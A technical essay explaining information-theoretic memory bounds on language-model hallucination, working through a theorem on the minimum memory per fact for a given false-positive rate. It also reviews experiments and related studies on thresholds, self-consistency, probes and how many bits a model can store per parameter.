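Letting the model forget some facts reduces the minimum memory by only slightly more than the share forgotten. If the model may reject a fifth of the facts, the minimum falls from 58 to 46 bits per fact. If it may reject half, the minimum is 28.5 bits. These averages include the rejected facts, so the model still needs about 57 bits for each fact it accepts.

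The memory needed per fact grows only logarithmically with the size of the universe. In a sparse universe, doubling the number of claims adds 1−ε_K bits per fact, at most one bit. Lengthening the strings from 15 to 16 letters makes the universe 26 times as large and adds 4.7 bits per fact, bringing the total to about 63.

Learning a pattern reduces the memory needed, because a rule that excludes half the universe saves about one bit per fact. The prefix and check-digit rules therefore reduce the memory needed for an exact list from about 18 bits per ISBN to 5.7. The rules also take up some memory, but the model stores them only once.

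### Two bits per fact and no false acceptances

With 2 bits per fact, a model has about 30,000 bits (3.8 kilobytes) for the 15,145 strings, while an exact list takes 110 kilobytes. If the model must never accept a false string, the formula gives a maximum recall of about 3.5%, so the model can accept at most about 535 of the strings and must reject the other 14,600.

A very simple strategy, memorising every fact that begins with the letter A and rejecting everything else, comes close to this limit. About one string in 26 begins with A, so recall is about 3.8%. An exact list of these facts still takes 58 bits per listed fact, because the number of possible strings and the number of facts have both fallen by a factor of 26. Averaged over all the facts, including those not listed, this is 2.23 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 2.18 for the same recall.

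The same strategy works for any recall if the model covers a larger or smaller part of the universe. It never needs more than about 0.53 bits per fact above the minimum. To avoid false acceptances altogether, the model therefore needs only a fixed part of the universe to memorise and enough memory for an exact list of the facts in it.

Allowing the same model to wrongly accept one string in a million raises its recall from 3.5% to 13% of the facts, or about 1,900 strings. It will then also accept about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ false strings. Someone who asks about random strings will rarely come across one of these, but someone who searches for strings that the model accepts will find almost only false ones.

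### Where the cost stops rising

As the false-positive rate falls in a finite universe, the required memory at first follows the formula for an unbounded universe, then levels off near the memory needed to store an exact list. The table gives the minimum memory per fact for a model that accepts every fact. The first universe contains ten trillion 13-digit numbers, of which 100 million are facts. The second contains the 15-letter strings, of which 15,145 are facts.

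| False-positive rate | 13-digit numbers | 15-letter strings | Unbounded universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| 1 in a billion | 18.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 18.1 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| Exactly zero | 18.1 | 58.1 | No finite amount |

The curve flattens at a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for 13-digit numbers and around one in 10¹⁷ for 15-letter strings. Both rates are close to the density n/u, where the model accepts about one non-fact for every fact.

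Guo and Li calculate the first correction to their formula when the universe is sparse but finite. For a model that accepts every fact at a low false-positive rate, the correction reduces the minimum by about 0.72 bits divided by the number of false acceptances per fact. At a rate of 1%, the model for 13-digit numbers accepts 1,000 non-facts per fact, so the reduction is less than a thousandth of a bit. The unbounded formula is therefore accurate as long as false acceptances far outnumber the facts. Near the turning point it overestimates the minimum, and below that point the error grows as the rate falls.

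We can find the whole curve by dividing the task into two steps. A filter that accepts every fact narrows the universe to the claims it accepts. A second, exact list could then pick out the facts among them. Together they identify the facts exactly, so they can't take less memory than a single exact list for the whole universe. The minimum memory for the filter is therefore the memory for the single list minus the memory for the second one. *ChainedFilter* (Li et al., 2023) also treats filters and exact lists as one problem, described by the false-positive rate and the ratio of non-facts to facts.

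At the turning point, the filter accepts n facts and about n non-facts. To reject all the non-facts, it must pick out the n facts from about 2n claims, which takes about 2 more bits of memory per fact. If the filter accepts only one non-fact for every ten facts, removing the remaining errors takes about half a bit more per fact.

This qualifies Guo and Li's remark about the last few errors. For the 15-letter strings, a model needs 56 bits per fact to reduce its false acceptances to the number of facts, and only 2 more bits per fact to remove them all. Most of the memory goes toward the many tenfold cuts needed to bring the false-positive rate down to n/u.

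### What "infinite" means here

Zero false positives requires a finite amount of memory per fact in any finite universe of claims, but no fixed amount is enough for every such universe. With 100 bits per fact, a model can avoid every error if there are at most about 5 × 10²⁹ claims for each fact. In a larger universe, it must accept some non-facts or reject some facts. If the universe keeps growing and the model still accepts no non-facts, its recall falls towards zero.

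The exact list of 15,145 strings takes only 110 kilobytes, so the infinite memory requirement also doesn't imply that a computer would have trouble storing the facts in a realistic case. How much of a language model's capacity goes to such facts is a separate question.

Far more claims are possible about dissertation titles. Suppose each claim pairs a known author with a title of 15 words, and each word can be any of 50,000. Every author then has one true title and about 3 × 10⁷⁰ false ones. This overstates the number of plausible titles, since most of these strings of words make no sense. Even with this many false titles, a model would need only about 236 bits, or 29 bytes, per author to accept every true title and reject every false one.

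Those 29 bytes are essentially the space needed to store the title itself in compressed form. Each additional word adds 15.6 bits, and the total has no upper limit because titles can be any length. A model allowed to accept one false title in a billion needs only about 30 bits per author, or just under four bytes, however long the titles are.

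## Why thresholds and self-checks do not remove the errors

A model can give each claim a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no answer, where the score is its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Guo and Li prove that a model making the best use of limited memory gives some falsehoods exactly the same score as the facts. A threshold of 0.7 would remove the errors if facts scored around 0.9 and those falsehoods scored around 0.5, but when the scores are equal, any threshold that rejects the falsehoods also rejects the facts.

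### The best scores for a given memory

Language-model training usually measures error by logarithmic loss, or log loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the truth. For a score of x, the loss is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1−x) if it is a non-fact, where ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 on a fact and 1.61 on a non-fact. A score of 1 on a non-fact gives an infinite loss, so one might expect a well-trained model to give doubtful claims low scores.

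Guo and Li limit the average loss to L_K for facts and L_N for non-facts, then look for the score distributions that meet both limits with the least memory. A model that gives every claim the same score needs no memory, so the theorem covers only limits that no single score can meet. In symbols, L_K and L_N are both above zero and e^(−L_K) + e^(−L_N) > 1.

Exactly one pair of distributions is then optimal. Every fact gets the score x* = e^(−L_K). A fraction q* of the non-facts gets this score too, where

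q* = L_N / [−ln(1−x*)],

and all other non-facts get zero. The minimum memory per fact is log₂(1/q*) bits. If the limits are 0.223 for facts and 0.402 for non-facts, for example, x* is 0.8, q* is 25% and the model needs 2 bits per fact.

Guo and Li call the non-facts that share the facts' score a "hallucination channel". Its size depends only on memory. It equals the false-positive rate of an ideal filter that has the same memory and accepts every fact, because log₂(1/q*) is the 1978 memory bound for such filters. Letting the model express doubt doesn't shrink the set of falsehoods it confuses with facts.

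### Why middling scores don't help

Suppose a model gives some non-facts a score of 0.5 and gives no fact that score. The memory formula, KL(μ_K‖μ_N), sums only over scores that facts receive, so these non-facts don't affect it. The model could lower their scores to zero, which would remove their loss without using more memory. It therefore gains nothing by hedging on claims that can already be identified as false by their score.

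A middling score can therefore be useful only if some facts have it too. We can test whether that helps with a model that has 2 bits per fact and divides the facts into two halves. One half gets a high score shared with 1/16 of the non-facts, and the other gets a lower score shared with 1/4 of them. This uses ½ × log₂ 8 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 2 bits per fact. If facts and non-facts count equally, the best scores for the two halves are 0.89 and 0.67, and the average losses on facts and non-facts add up to 0.67. A model that gives all facts one score has a lower total loss, 0.63, with the same memory.

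Guo and Li's proof covers every possible distribution of scores. They first show that, for any distribution of scores on non-facts, the best distribution on facts is the same one reweighted toward higher scores. Every score that a fact receives is therefore also given to some non-facts.

The next step is to find the best scores for non-facts. Giving a non-fact the same score as some facts saves memory but adds loss, and a curve describes this trade-off at each score. The optimal distribution can use only the scores where the curve is lowest. The curve starts at zero, rises, dips once and then climbs without limit as the score approaches 1, so it can have at most two lowest points, at a score of zero and at the bottom of the dip.

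Facts can't score zero, since that would give them infinite loss, so they all score x*, the bottom of the dip. The model has to give some non-facts a score of zero and others a score of x*. If every non-fact scored zero, any positive score would identify a fact with certainty, which takes infinite memory. If every non-fact scored x*, facts and non-facts would all have the same score, and the model couldn't tell any claims apart.

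### What a threshold can do

A threshold at or below x* accepts every fact and the whole hallucination channel, while any higher threshold rejects everything. With 2 bits per fact, the 100 million real ISBNs would share their score with about 2.5 trillion other 13-digit numbers, and no later step that uses only the score could separate them.

If a developer accepted a random half of the claims that score x*, this would keep 50% of the facts and 12.5% of the non-facts. But by the formula for yes-or-no answers, a model designed to accept half the facts could use the same 2 bits to reach a false-positive rate of about 1.6%. A developer who prefers fewer false acceptances to high recall therefore does much better by training for that trade-off than by filtering the scores of a model trained on log loss.

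The scores of facts and falsehoods tie exactly only at the optimum. Scores in trained models are more spread out, so a threshold can remove some errors, but it also removes some facts. Guo and Li's yes-or-no bound still applies, because a score followed by a threshold is a two-sided filter.

### How confident the model is in its falsehoods

Memory determines how many non-facts share the facts' score, but not how high that score is. The score also depends on how heavily training weights facts against non-facts. In Guo and Li's experiments, the average loss on facts counts λ times as much as the average loss on non-facts. They don't give a formula for the resulting score, but one follows from their training loss. If memory is fixed, so is q*, and the loss is proportional to

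−λ ln x − q* ln(1−x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score:

x* = λ/(λ + q*).

At equal weight, training treats facts and non-facts as equally common. Out of 100 of each, a model with 2 bits per fact confuses 25 non-facts with facts. Of the 125 claims that share the high score, 100 are true, so the correct probability is 80%. The table gives the score for other weights and amounts of memory.

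| Weight of facts against non-facts (λ) | 1 bit per fact (q* = 50%) | 2 bits per fact (q* = 25%) | 6.64 bits per fact (q* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1 to 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

The last row is close to the true density of ISBNs among 13-digit numbers. A model trained with that weight and 2 bits per fact would give every real ISBN a score of 0.00004. This is the right probability that a randomly drawn number with that score is a real ISBN, because about 25,000 unused numbers share the score with each real one. The model would have no high-confidence hallucinations, but it also wouldn't be confident about any fact.

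Guo and Li's conclusion that the best strategy gives high confidence to some non-facts therefore depends on the training mix. The shared score is above one half only if λ is greater than q*. In their experiments with small models, λ ranges from 0.25 to 8, so the formula gives scores between 0.5 and 0.97 for a model with 2 bits per fact. A score of 0.8 would be accurate for someone who asks about real and false ISBNs equally often, but far too high for someone who tries random numbers.

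Changing the weight given to facts in training may also change how much a model remembers about them. Guo and Li found that small models trained with more weight on facts stored less information about them, which enlarges the hallucination channel. They recommend emphasising the rejection of non-facts in training. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes earlier work in which mixing random facts with more structured data also changed how a model divided its capacity between the two, sometimes abruptly.

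### Asking the same model again

A developer might instead ask the model the same question several times, have it check its own answer, or let it reason at length. Guo and Li's bound holds however much computation the model does before it answers, so a majority vote over fifteen answers counts as one long query, and so does an answer followed by a check. The data-processing inequality implies that the bound for a single answer also applies to both.

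Repetition can still cancel out random variation. If a model accepts a certain fact 80% of the time and a certain falsehood 30% of the time, a majority vote over repeated answers will usually get both right. If it accepts both 80% of the time, a vote makes it more consistent but not more accurate. An optimal model would behave this way if it gave both claims a score of 0.8 and accepted each claim with probability equal to its score.

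*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that repetition doesn't expose. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the default. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites the results for semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. The detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

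The low figure follows partly from the definition, since a detector that relies on disagreement between answers can't flag an error when all the answers agree. But self-consistent errors were also at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on questions that depend on memory, without outside sources, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations. Hallucination rates changed largely because models attempted more or fewer questions. Some attempted more and made more errors, while others declined more often and made fewer errors without becoming more accurate. Some models also invented details to support a wrong first answer.

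These results are consistent with a memory limit but don't prove that it caused the errors. For example, a model can repeat a mistake because its training text contained it. *The Cost of Compression* (2026), which derives a separate memory bound for answering questions, treats compression as one of several causes of hallucination.

### Models that don't use all they have stored

The bound limits what a model can do with the information in its weights, but a real model may use that information poorly. In that case, better thresholds, training or reasoning can reduce both kinds of error at once.

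In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half were valid, and the other half contained a change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. But its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a wider margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%.

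The prompt in this test contained everything the model needed, so the gain has nothing to do with memory for facts and shows only that a badly placed threshold can hide information a model has. When Villuri and colleagues tested models on maze paths too long for them to follow, neither the strength of the models' preference nor their internal activity gave much information about the right answer, and moving the threshold can't help when that information is missing.

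Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for information about memorised facts that models hold but don't use. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is correct. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on the models' outputs did. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

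When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated highest, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. For 9% of the questions, the probe rated the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts.

These findings are consistent with the theorem. Gekhman and colleagues kept knowledge of the test facts out of the probe's training data, so the extra information must have come from the model's weights. The models' outputs didn't reflect this information, so the models were performing below the optimum. The probe's judgments also depend on the weights, so the same bound applies to them.

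The probe didn't come close to removing the errors either. The 1,000 samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe selected one for only about half of those questions. Some of its success may also have come from the wording of the answers. Villuri and colleagues found that, when models write their own answers, a simple classifier using only ten features of the visible text can match or beat a probe.

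### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Several studies have found internal signals that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar subjects. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified features in the Gemma 2 models that activate for known people and places, and others that activate for unknown ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default. Circuits that respond to a known entity can override the refusal, sometimes wrongly.

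Recognising an author's name takes much less memory than storing the titles of everything the author wrote. A model that recognises names can reject any claim about an author who was not in its training data, which rules out a large share of the possible claims with little memory. It still has to tell a recognised author's real titles from plausible false ones, and the memory bound applies to that smaller set of claims.

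Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that internal signals work much less well within this smaller set. They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual questions, then divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measuring how much the model's output changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the name and the city often appear together in its training text.

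For LLaMA, existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Similarly, when trained to refuse, the model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

Associated errors resemble the hallucination channel because the model processes them much as it processes facts. Some of this similarity comes from the sorting method, but Cheang and colleagues also found it in measurements they hadn't used for sorting. They attribute these errors to misleading associations rather than a lack of memory, so the study doesn't directly test Guo and Li's explanation.

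Unassociated errors made up 84% of LLaMA's wrong answers, and its internal activity usually distinguished them from correct ones. An optimal model would have used this information to reject them, so LLaMA was well short of the optimum. Associated errors made up about 1% of wrong answers about subjects with the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 29% for those with the most-visited pages, so detectors based on internal signals are likely to miss more of the errors about popular subjects.

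## What experiments show, and how much memory models give to facts

The theorem describes the best scores that any model with limited memory could give, and ordinary training might not come close to them. Guo and Li checked this with small networks that learned random strings and with a pretrained language model that learned random numbers and ISBNs. In both tests, some non-facts scored as high as the facts.

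### Learning random strings from scratch

The facts in the first test were the 15,145 random strings whose exact list takes 58 bits per string to store. Guo and Li trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, but with only two layers. Each network read one string and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The networks came in three sizes, with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters (the numbers that make up a network's weights), or 0.58, 1 and 2.18 parameters per fact.

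Each training round used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. After 30,000 rounds, a network had trained on every fact 30,000 times. Guo and Li trained networks of each size with four weights on facts (λ = 0.25, 1, 4 and 8). Each network then scored all the facts and 200,000 random non-facts.

Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored in the same high range as the facts, as the theorem predicts. The overlap was clearest when the facts' scores lay close together. The results fit the theory least closely with a low λ, the setting Guo and Li recommend. The scores of both facts and non-facts spread out at that setting, which they attribute to the network's architecture and the function that produces its final score.

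To measure the fit, Guo and Li sorted the scores into 50 bins and calculated the KL divergence between the facts' scores and the non-facts' scores. The divergence was about 12% above the minimum possible for any scores with the same average losses.

This comparison could not have disproved the memory bound, because the minimum covers every pair of score distributions with those losses, including the network's own. The measured value can't be below that minimum, apart from small binning errors. It could have been much higher, though, because a network can reach the same losses with scores that require more memory. The 12% figure shows that ordinary training came close to the best possible pattern of scores.

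The test measured scores rather than memory itself, but in a sparse universe the divergence gives a lower bound on the bits per fact that a network has stored. By this measure, the networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

### Making the facts less rare

The theorem assumes that facts are a tiny share of all claims. To test how much this assumption matters, Guo and Li kept the number of facts at 15,145 and reduced the total number of claims until facts made up as much as 30% of them.

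| Density (p) | Weight on facts (λ) | Measured bits per fact | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.86 | 2.75 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.95 | 2.04 | 1.45 |

At the lowest density, the bounds imply that the hallucination channel contains about 33% of non-facts when λ is 1 and about 40% when λ is 4.

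The ratio rises at a density of 0.3, which Guo and Li attribute to a change in how training proceeds when facts are common. But the measured values at that density, 3.86 and 2.95 bits per fact, can't be amounts of stored information. When 30% of claims are facts, an exact list takes only 2.94 bits per fact, and no network can hold more information about the facts than an exact list does.

These numbers appear to be KL divergences, which exceed the minimum memory when facts are common. If the bounds of 2.75 and 2.04 bits are also divergences, they correspond to about 1.8 and 1.5 bits of memory per fact under the inequality for finite universes. Those amounts are slightly above the bounds of 1.6 and 1.3 bits at the lowest density, so the network may have stored similar amounts in all three universes. The ratios of 1.40 and 1.45 therefore don't mean that it used 40% or 45% more memory than necessary.

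The density of the main test is also unclear. Guo and Li's appendix gives it as about 0.003, which implies about five million possible strings. But there are 26¹⁵ strings of 15 letters, which would make the density about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. Either the test used far fewer possible strings than the paper states, or the reported density is wrong.

The comparison with the theorem is almost the same whichever universe size is right, because at a density of 0.003 the correction to the bound is less than 0.005 bits per fact. But an exact list, which has no false positives, would take 9.8 bits per string in the smaller universe and 58 in the larger one.

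### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

A pretrained model has already learned a lot about language and numbers, which might help it memorise new facts. To test this, Guo and Li taught 10,000 facts to Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They left its original weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. An adapter adjusts such a table by adding the product of two much thinner tables, and training changes only the thin ones. The rank is the width of the thin tables. For a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, a rank-2 adapter has 8,192 parameters, while the table itself has about 4.2 million.

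Guo and Li's adapters had 104,448 parameters at rank 2 and 208,896 at rank 4, at most about one for every 10,000 in the original model. The facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs from the Open Library catalogue. Guo and Li used rank 4 for the random numbers and both ranks for the ISBNs. They tested each of these three combinations with four values of λ, for a total of twelve runs.

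In all twelve, the measured divergence was 14–22% above the minimum for the observed losses. Facts again clustered around one high score, along with some non-facts, although the match was looser than in the first test. The results for ISBNs and random numbers fell in the same range. Guo and Li conclude that pretraining makes the model learn faster but doesn't measurably change the trade-off between memory and errors.

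Later work supports this for facts without any pattern. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random sequences, using both a small pretrained model and an untrained model of the same design. When training could also adjust the overall scale of the untrained model's outputs, most adapters stored 2–7% more per parameter on the untrained model than on the pretrained one.

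We can learn much less from the ISBN runs about facts that follow patterns. To make a false ISBN, Guo and Li took the first four digits from a real one, chose the next eight at random and calculated the correct check digit. Four digits can identify a country but not a publisher, so a model that had learned which publishers' blocks were in use could reject some false ISBNs without memorising individual ISBNs.

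The comparison with the minimum can't show whether the model rejected false ISBNs by rule. Doing so would lower its losses, which would raise both the measured divergence and the minimum, so the ratio could stay the same. Testing whether patterns save memory would require comparing the losses on ISBNs and random numbers for adapters of the same size.

Some of the ISBNs treated as false belong to real books, because Guo and Li excluded only the 10,000 ISBNs on their list, and roughly one in 20 well-formed ISBNs belongs to a book. The model therefore learned which ISBNs were on the list, which is the task in the theorem, rather than which books exist.

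### What the experiments leave untested

None of the runs was meant to bring the false-positive rate close to zero. The bounds in the density test correspond to hallucination channels of 15–40% of non-facts. Even the largest of the small networks, at about 2 bits per parameter, would have a channel of around 5%. A sample of 200,000 non-facts is also too small to measure rates far below one in 100,000. Therefore, only the proof supports the claim that memory grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

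Guo and Li also used a single random seed for every run. The seed fixes an experiment's random choices, such as which strings are facts and the model's initial weights. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much the 12% figure varies. The pattern is consistent across sizes, weights and tasks, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but small differences between runs could be due to chance.

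### How many bits a parameter can hold

The small networks had room for only a few bits per fact. Whether a large model has equally little room per fact depends on how much it can store in total and how much of that goes to random facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the total storage of language models using biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, which gives about 47 bits of information per person. Since they knew how much information the biographies contained, they could calculate from a model's losses how much of it the model had learned. With enough training, models of many sizes and several designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

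Models needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter, meaning that each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 exposures, models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

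In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on meaningless sequences of 64 random tokens, the units of text a language model processes. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence carried 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The ICML 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6.

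Both studies measured what training achieved, so the true capacity could be higher. Later results vary with the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78–0.83 bits per parameter in small transformers that memorised random labels. *Linger and Lose* (2026) gave models more facts than they could store and varied the precision of their parameters, down to three possible values each. In some runs, the amount stored fell sharply and then fluctuated between low and partial levels.

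Guo and Li's adapters held far less, about 0.17 bits per parameter at rank 4 and 0.27 at rank 2. Guo and Li attribute this to the limited kind of change an adapter can make to a model. But Tan and colleagues found that well-trained adapters on a small model stored 2.0–3.4 bits per parameter, so that limit can't account for most of the gap.

Adapter placement probably explains some of it. Guo and Li attached their adapters only to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Tan and colleagues tested a smaller relative of Guo and Li's model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured 0.53 bits per parameter for adapters in the attention layers and 2.27 for adapters in the MLP layers, which process each position separately.

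Short training may account for more. Guo and Li's adapters were trained on each fact only 80 times, compared with 30,000 times in the first test. Halving the number of adapter parameters reduced the stored information by only about a fifth, from roughly 3.5 to 2.8 bits per fact. If the parameters had been storing as much as they could, the stored information should have fallen by about half.

The table collects these measurements. They count different things, so small differences between rows mean little. In particular, Guo and Li's figures include only the information that shows up in the scores.

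| Study | Training | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.5–3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78–0.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, whole small model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens, adapters on the same model | 2.0–3.4 |
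| Guo and Li | Random strings, whole small network | About 2 |
| Guo and Li | Random numbers and ISBNs, attention adapters | 0.17–0.27 |

### Room for 34 billion facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store two trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. If it used all of this for random facts at 58 bits each, it could hold an exact list of about 34 billion facts and never accept a false claim. If it accepted 1% of false claims, the same memory would be enough for about 300 billion facts.

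An exact list of the 100 million ISBNs, at 18 bits each, would take up less than a thousandth of this memory, so a model of this size has enough memory to reject every false ISBN. If it accepts some anyway, either too little of its memory is used for ISBNs after training or the model uses that memory poorly.

Other estimates suggest that models have less spare memory. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, cites this calculation.

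### Why random facts may get only a small share

Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, because training discourages memorisation and other knowledge competes for the same space.

Developers use regularisation techniques to stop a model from merely memorising its training data. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping ends training before the model fits every detail. Several theories of machine learning link good performance on new data to weights that contain little information about the training data. If these theories are right, training should favour such weights whenever this barely raises the loss. That would filter out noise, but also random facts, because they resemble noise.

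This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The theories show that a model with little information about its training data will do well on new data, but they don't show that successful models contain little. Guo and Li also cite work by Feldman and others showing that models sometimes need to memorise individual examples to be accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li used weight decay in their experiments, and their models still reached 2 bits per parameter.

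The argument from competition starts with an inequality. Suppose a model's training text depends on structured knowledge, such as grammar and arithmetic, and on random facts that are independent of it. Then

memory for random facts ≤ total memory − memory for structured knowledge.

Every bit of memory used for grammar is therefore unavailable for phone numbers. The inequality doesn't determine how the memory is divided, but training favors structure such as grammar. A grammatical rule improves predictions in nearly every sentence, while a stranger's phone number improves them only where that number appears. Learning the rule first can therefore lower the average loss much faster.

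Training a model of a given size on more text leaves less memory for each token. Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less about each passage and learned more general patterns.

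Allen-Zhu and Li measured the competition directly by mixing useful biographies with junk text. With seven parts junk to one part useful text, and 100 exposures to each useful fact, a model stored about 0.05 bits of useful knowledge per parameter, a twentieth of what it stored without junk. At this rate, a trillion parameters would hold an exact list of about 860 million random facts at 58 bits each, instead of 34 billion.

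The loss shrank as facts appeared more often, from a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to 3 at 300 and 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the factor at 100 exposures from 20 to 2, because the model learned by itself to prioritize text with the marker. A website's name at the start of each page could have the same effect. The share of memory that goes to facts therefore depends on how developers prepare the training text as well as on the size of the model.

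How much a model memorizes also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the training data for an adapter. With supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answers, the adapter stored 92% of the information in the secrets. With reinforcement learning, which only rewards good answers that the model produces itself, it stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so received no reward for it.

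### Facts that appear only a few times

Many random facts appear in the training text far fewer than 100 times. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2025) models language as a mixture of syntax and factual knowledge. It shows that an efficient compressor in this model learns common syntactic patterns first, then facts from most to least frequent.

According to Guo and Li, Pan and colleagues also trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times, their largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was correct about 40% of the time. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. When the models lacked a fact, they still wrote grammatical profiles, but with false details.

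Guo and Li present this as evidence that limited capacity causes errors, but limited capacity explains the small model's errors better than the large model's. At 2 bits per parameter, the small model could store about 36 bits per profile, less than the 47 bits in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The large model could store about 1,260 bits per profile, far more than it needed unless the profiles were very long, so it probably failed on rare people because it had seen them too few times.

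The theorem applies whether or not the model's memory is full, because its limit depends on how much information about the facts the weights contain. A full model needs more parameters or less competing training material, while a model with spare room needs to be trained on the rare facts more often.

Studies of deployed models show that they recall rare facts less reliably. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall improves with model size and topic frequency. It also cites earlier work in which a model's accuracy on a question closely followed the number of training documents that mentioned the subject. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that learning rare facts often takes disproportionately more data and that failures on them often appear as hallucinations. These findings are consistent with models giving little memory to rare facts, but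 also with models storing those facts and failing to retrieve them.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of their memory the most capable language models use for random facts. This share affects whether a model has room for an exact list of those facts, which takes 58 bits per fact. If a trillion-parameter model used 10% of its two trillion bits for a billion random facts, it would have 200 bits for each, more than enough for the list. If it used 0.1%, it would have only 2 bits for each, as in Guo and Li's small networks. A developer could estimate the share by adding invented facts to the training text at known frequencies and measuring how much the finished model had learned about them.

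## From judging claims to answering questions

Guo and Li's theorem concerns a model that accepts or rejects claims it is given. Most users ask questions instead, and the model has to supply the answers. It therefore needs memory for the answers and must also decide which questions to answer. That decision is another membership test, with possible questions in place of claims.

### A filter that stores answers

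Suppose people ask what year the book with a given ISBN came out, and there are 128 possible years. Storing one year takes 7 bits. *The Bloomier Filter* (Chazelle, Kilian and colleagues, 2004) presents a data structure that can store a year for every ISBN on a list without storing the ISBNs themselves.

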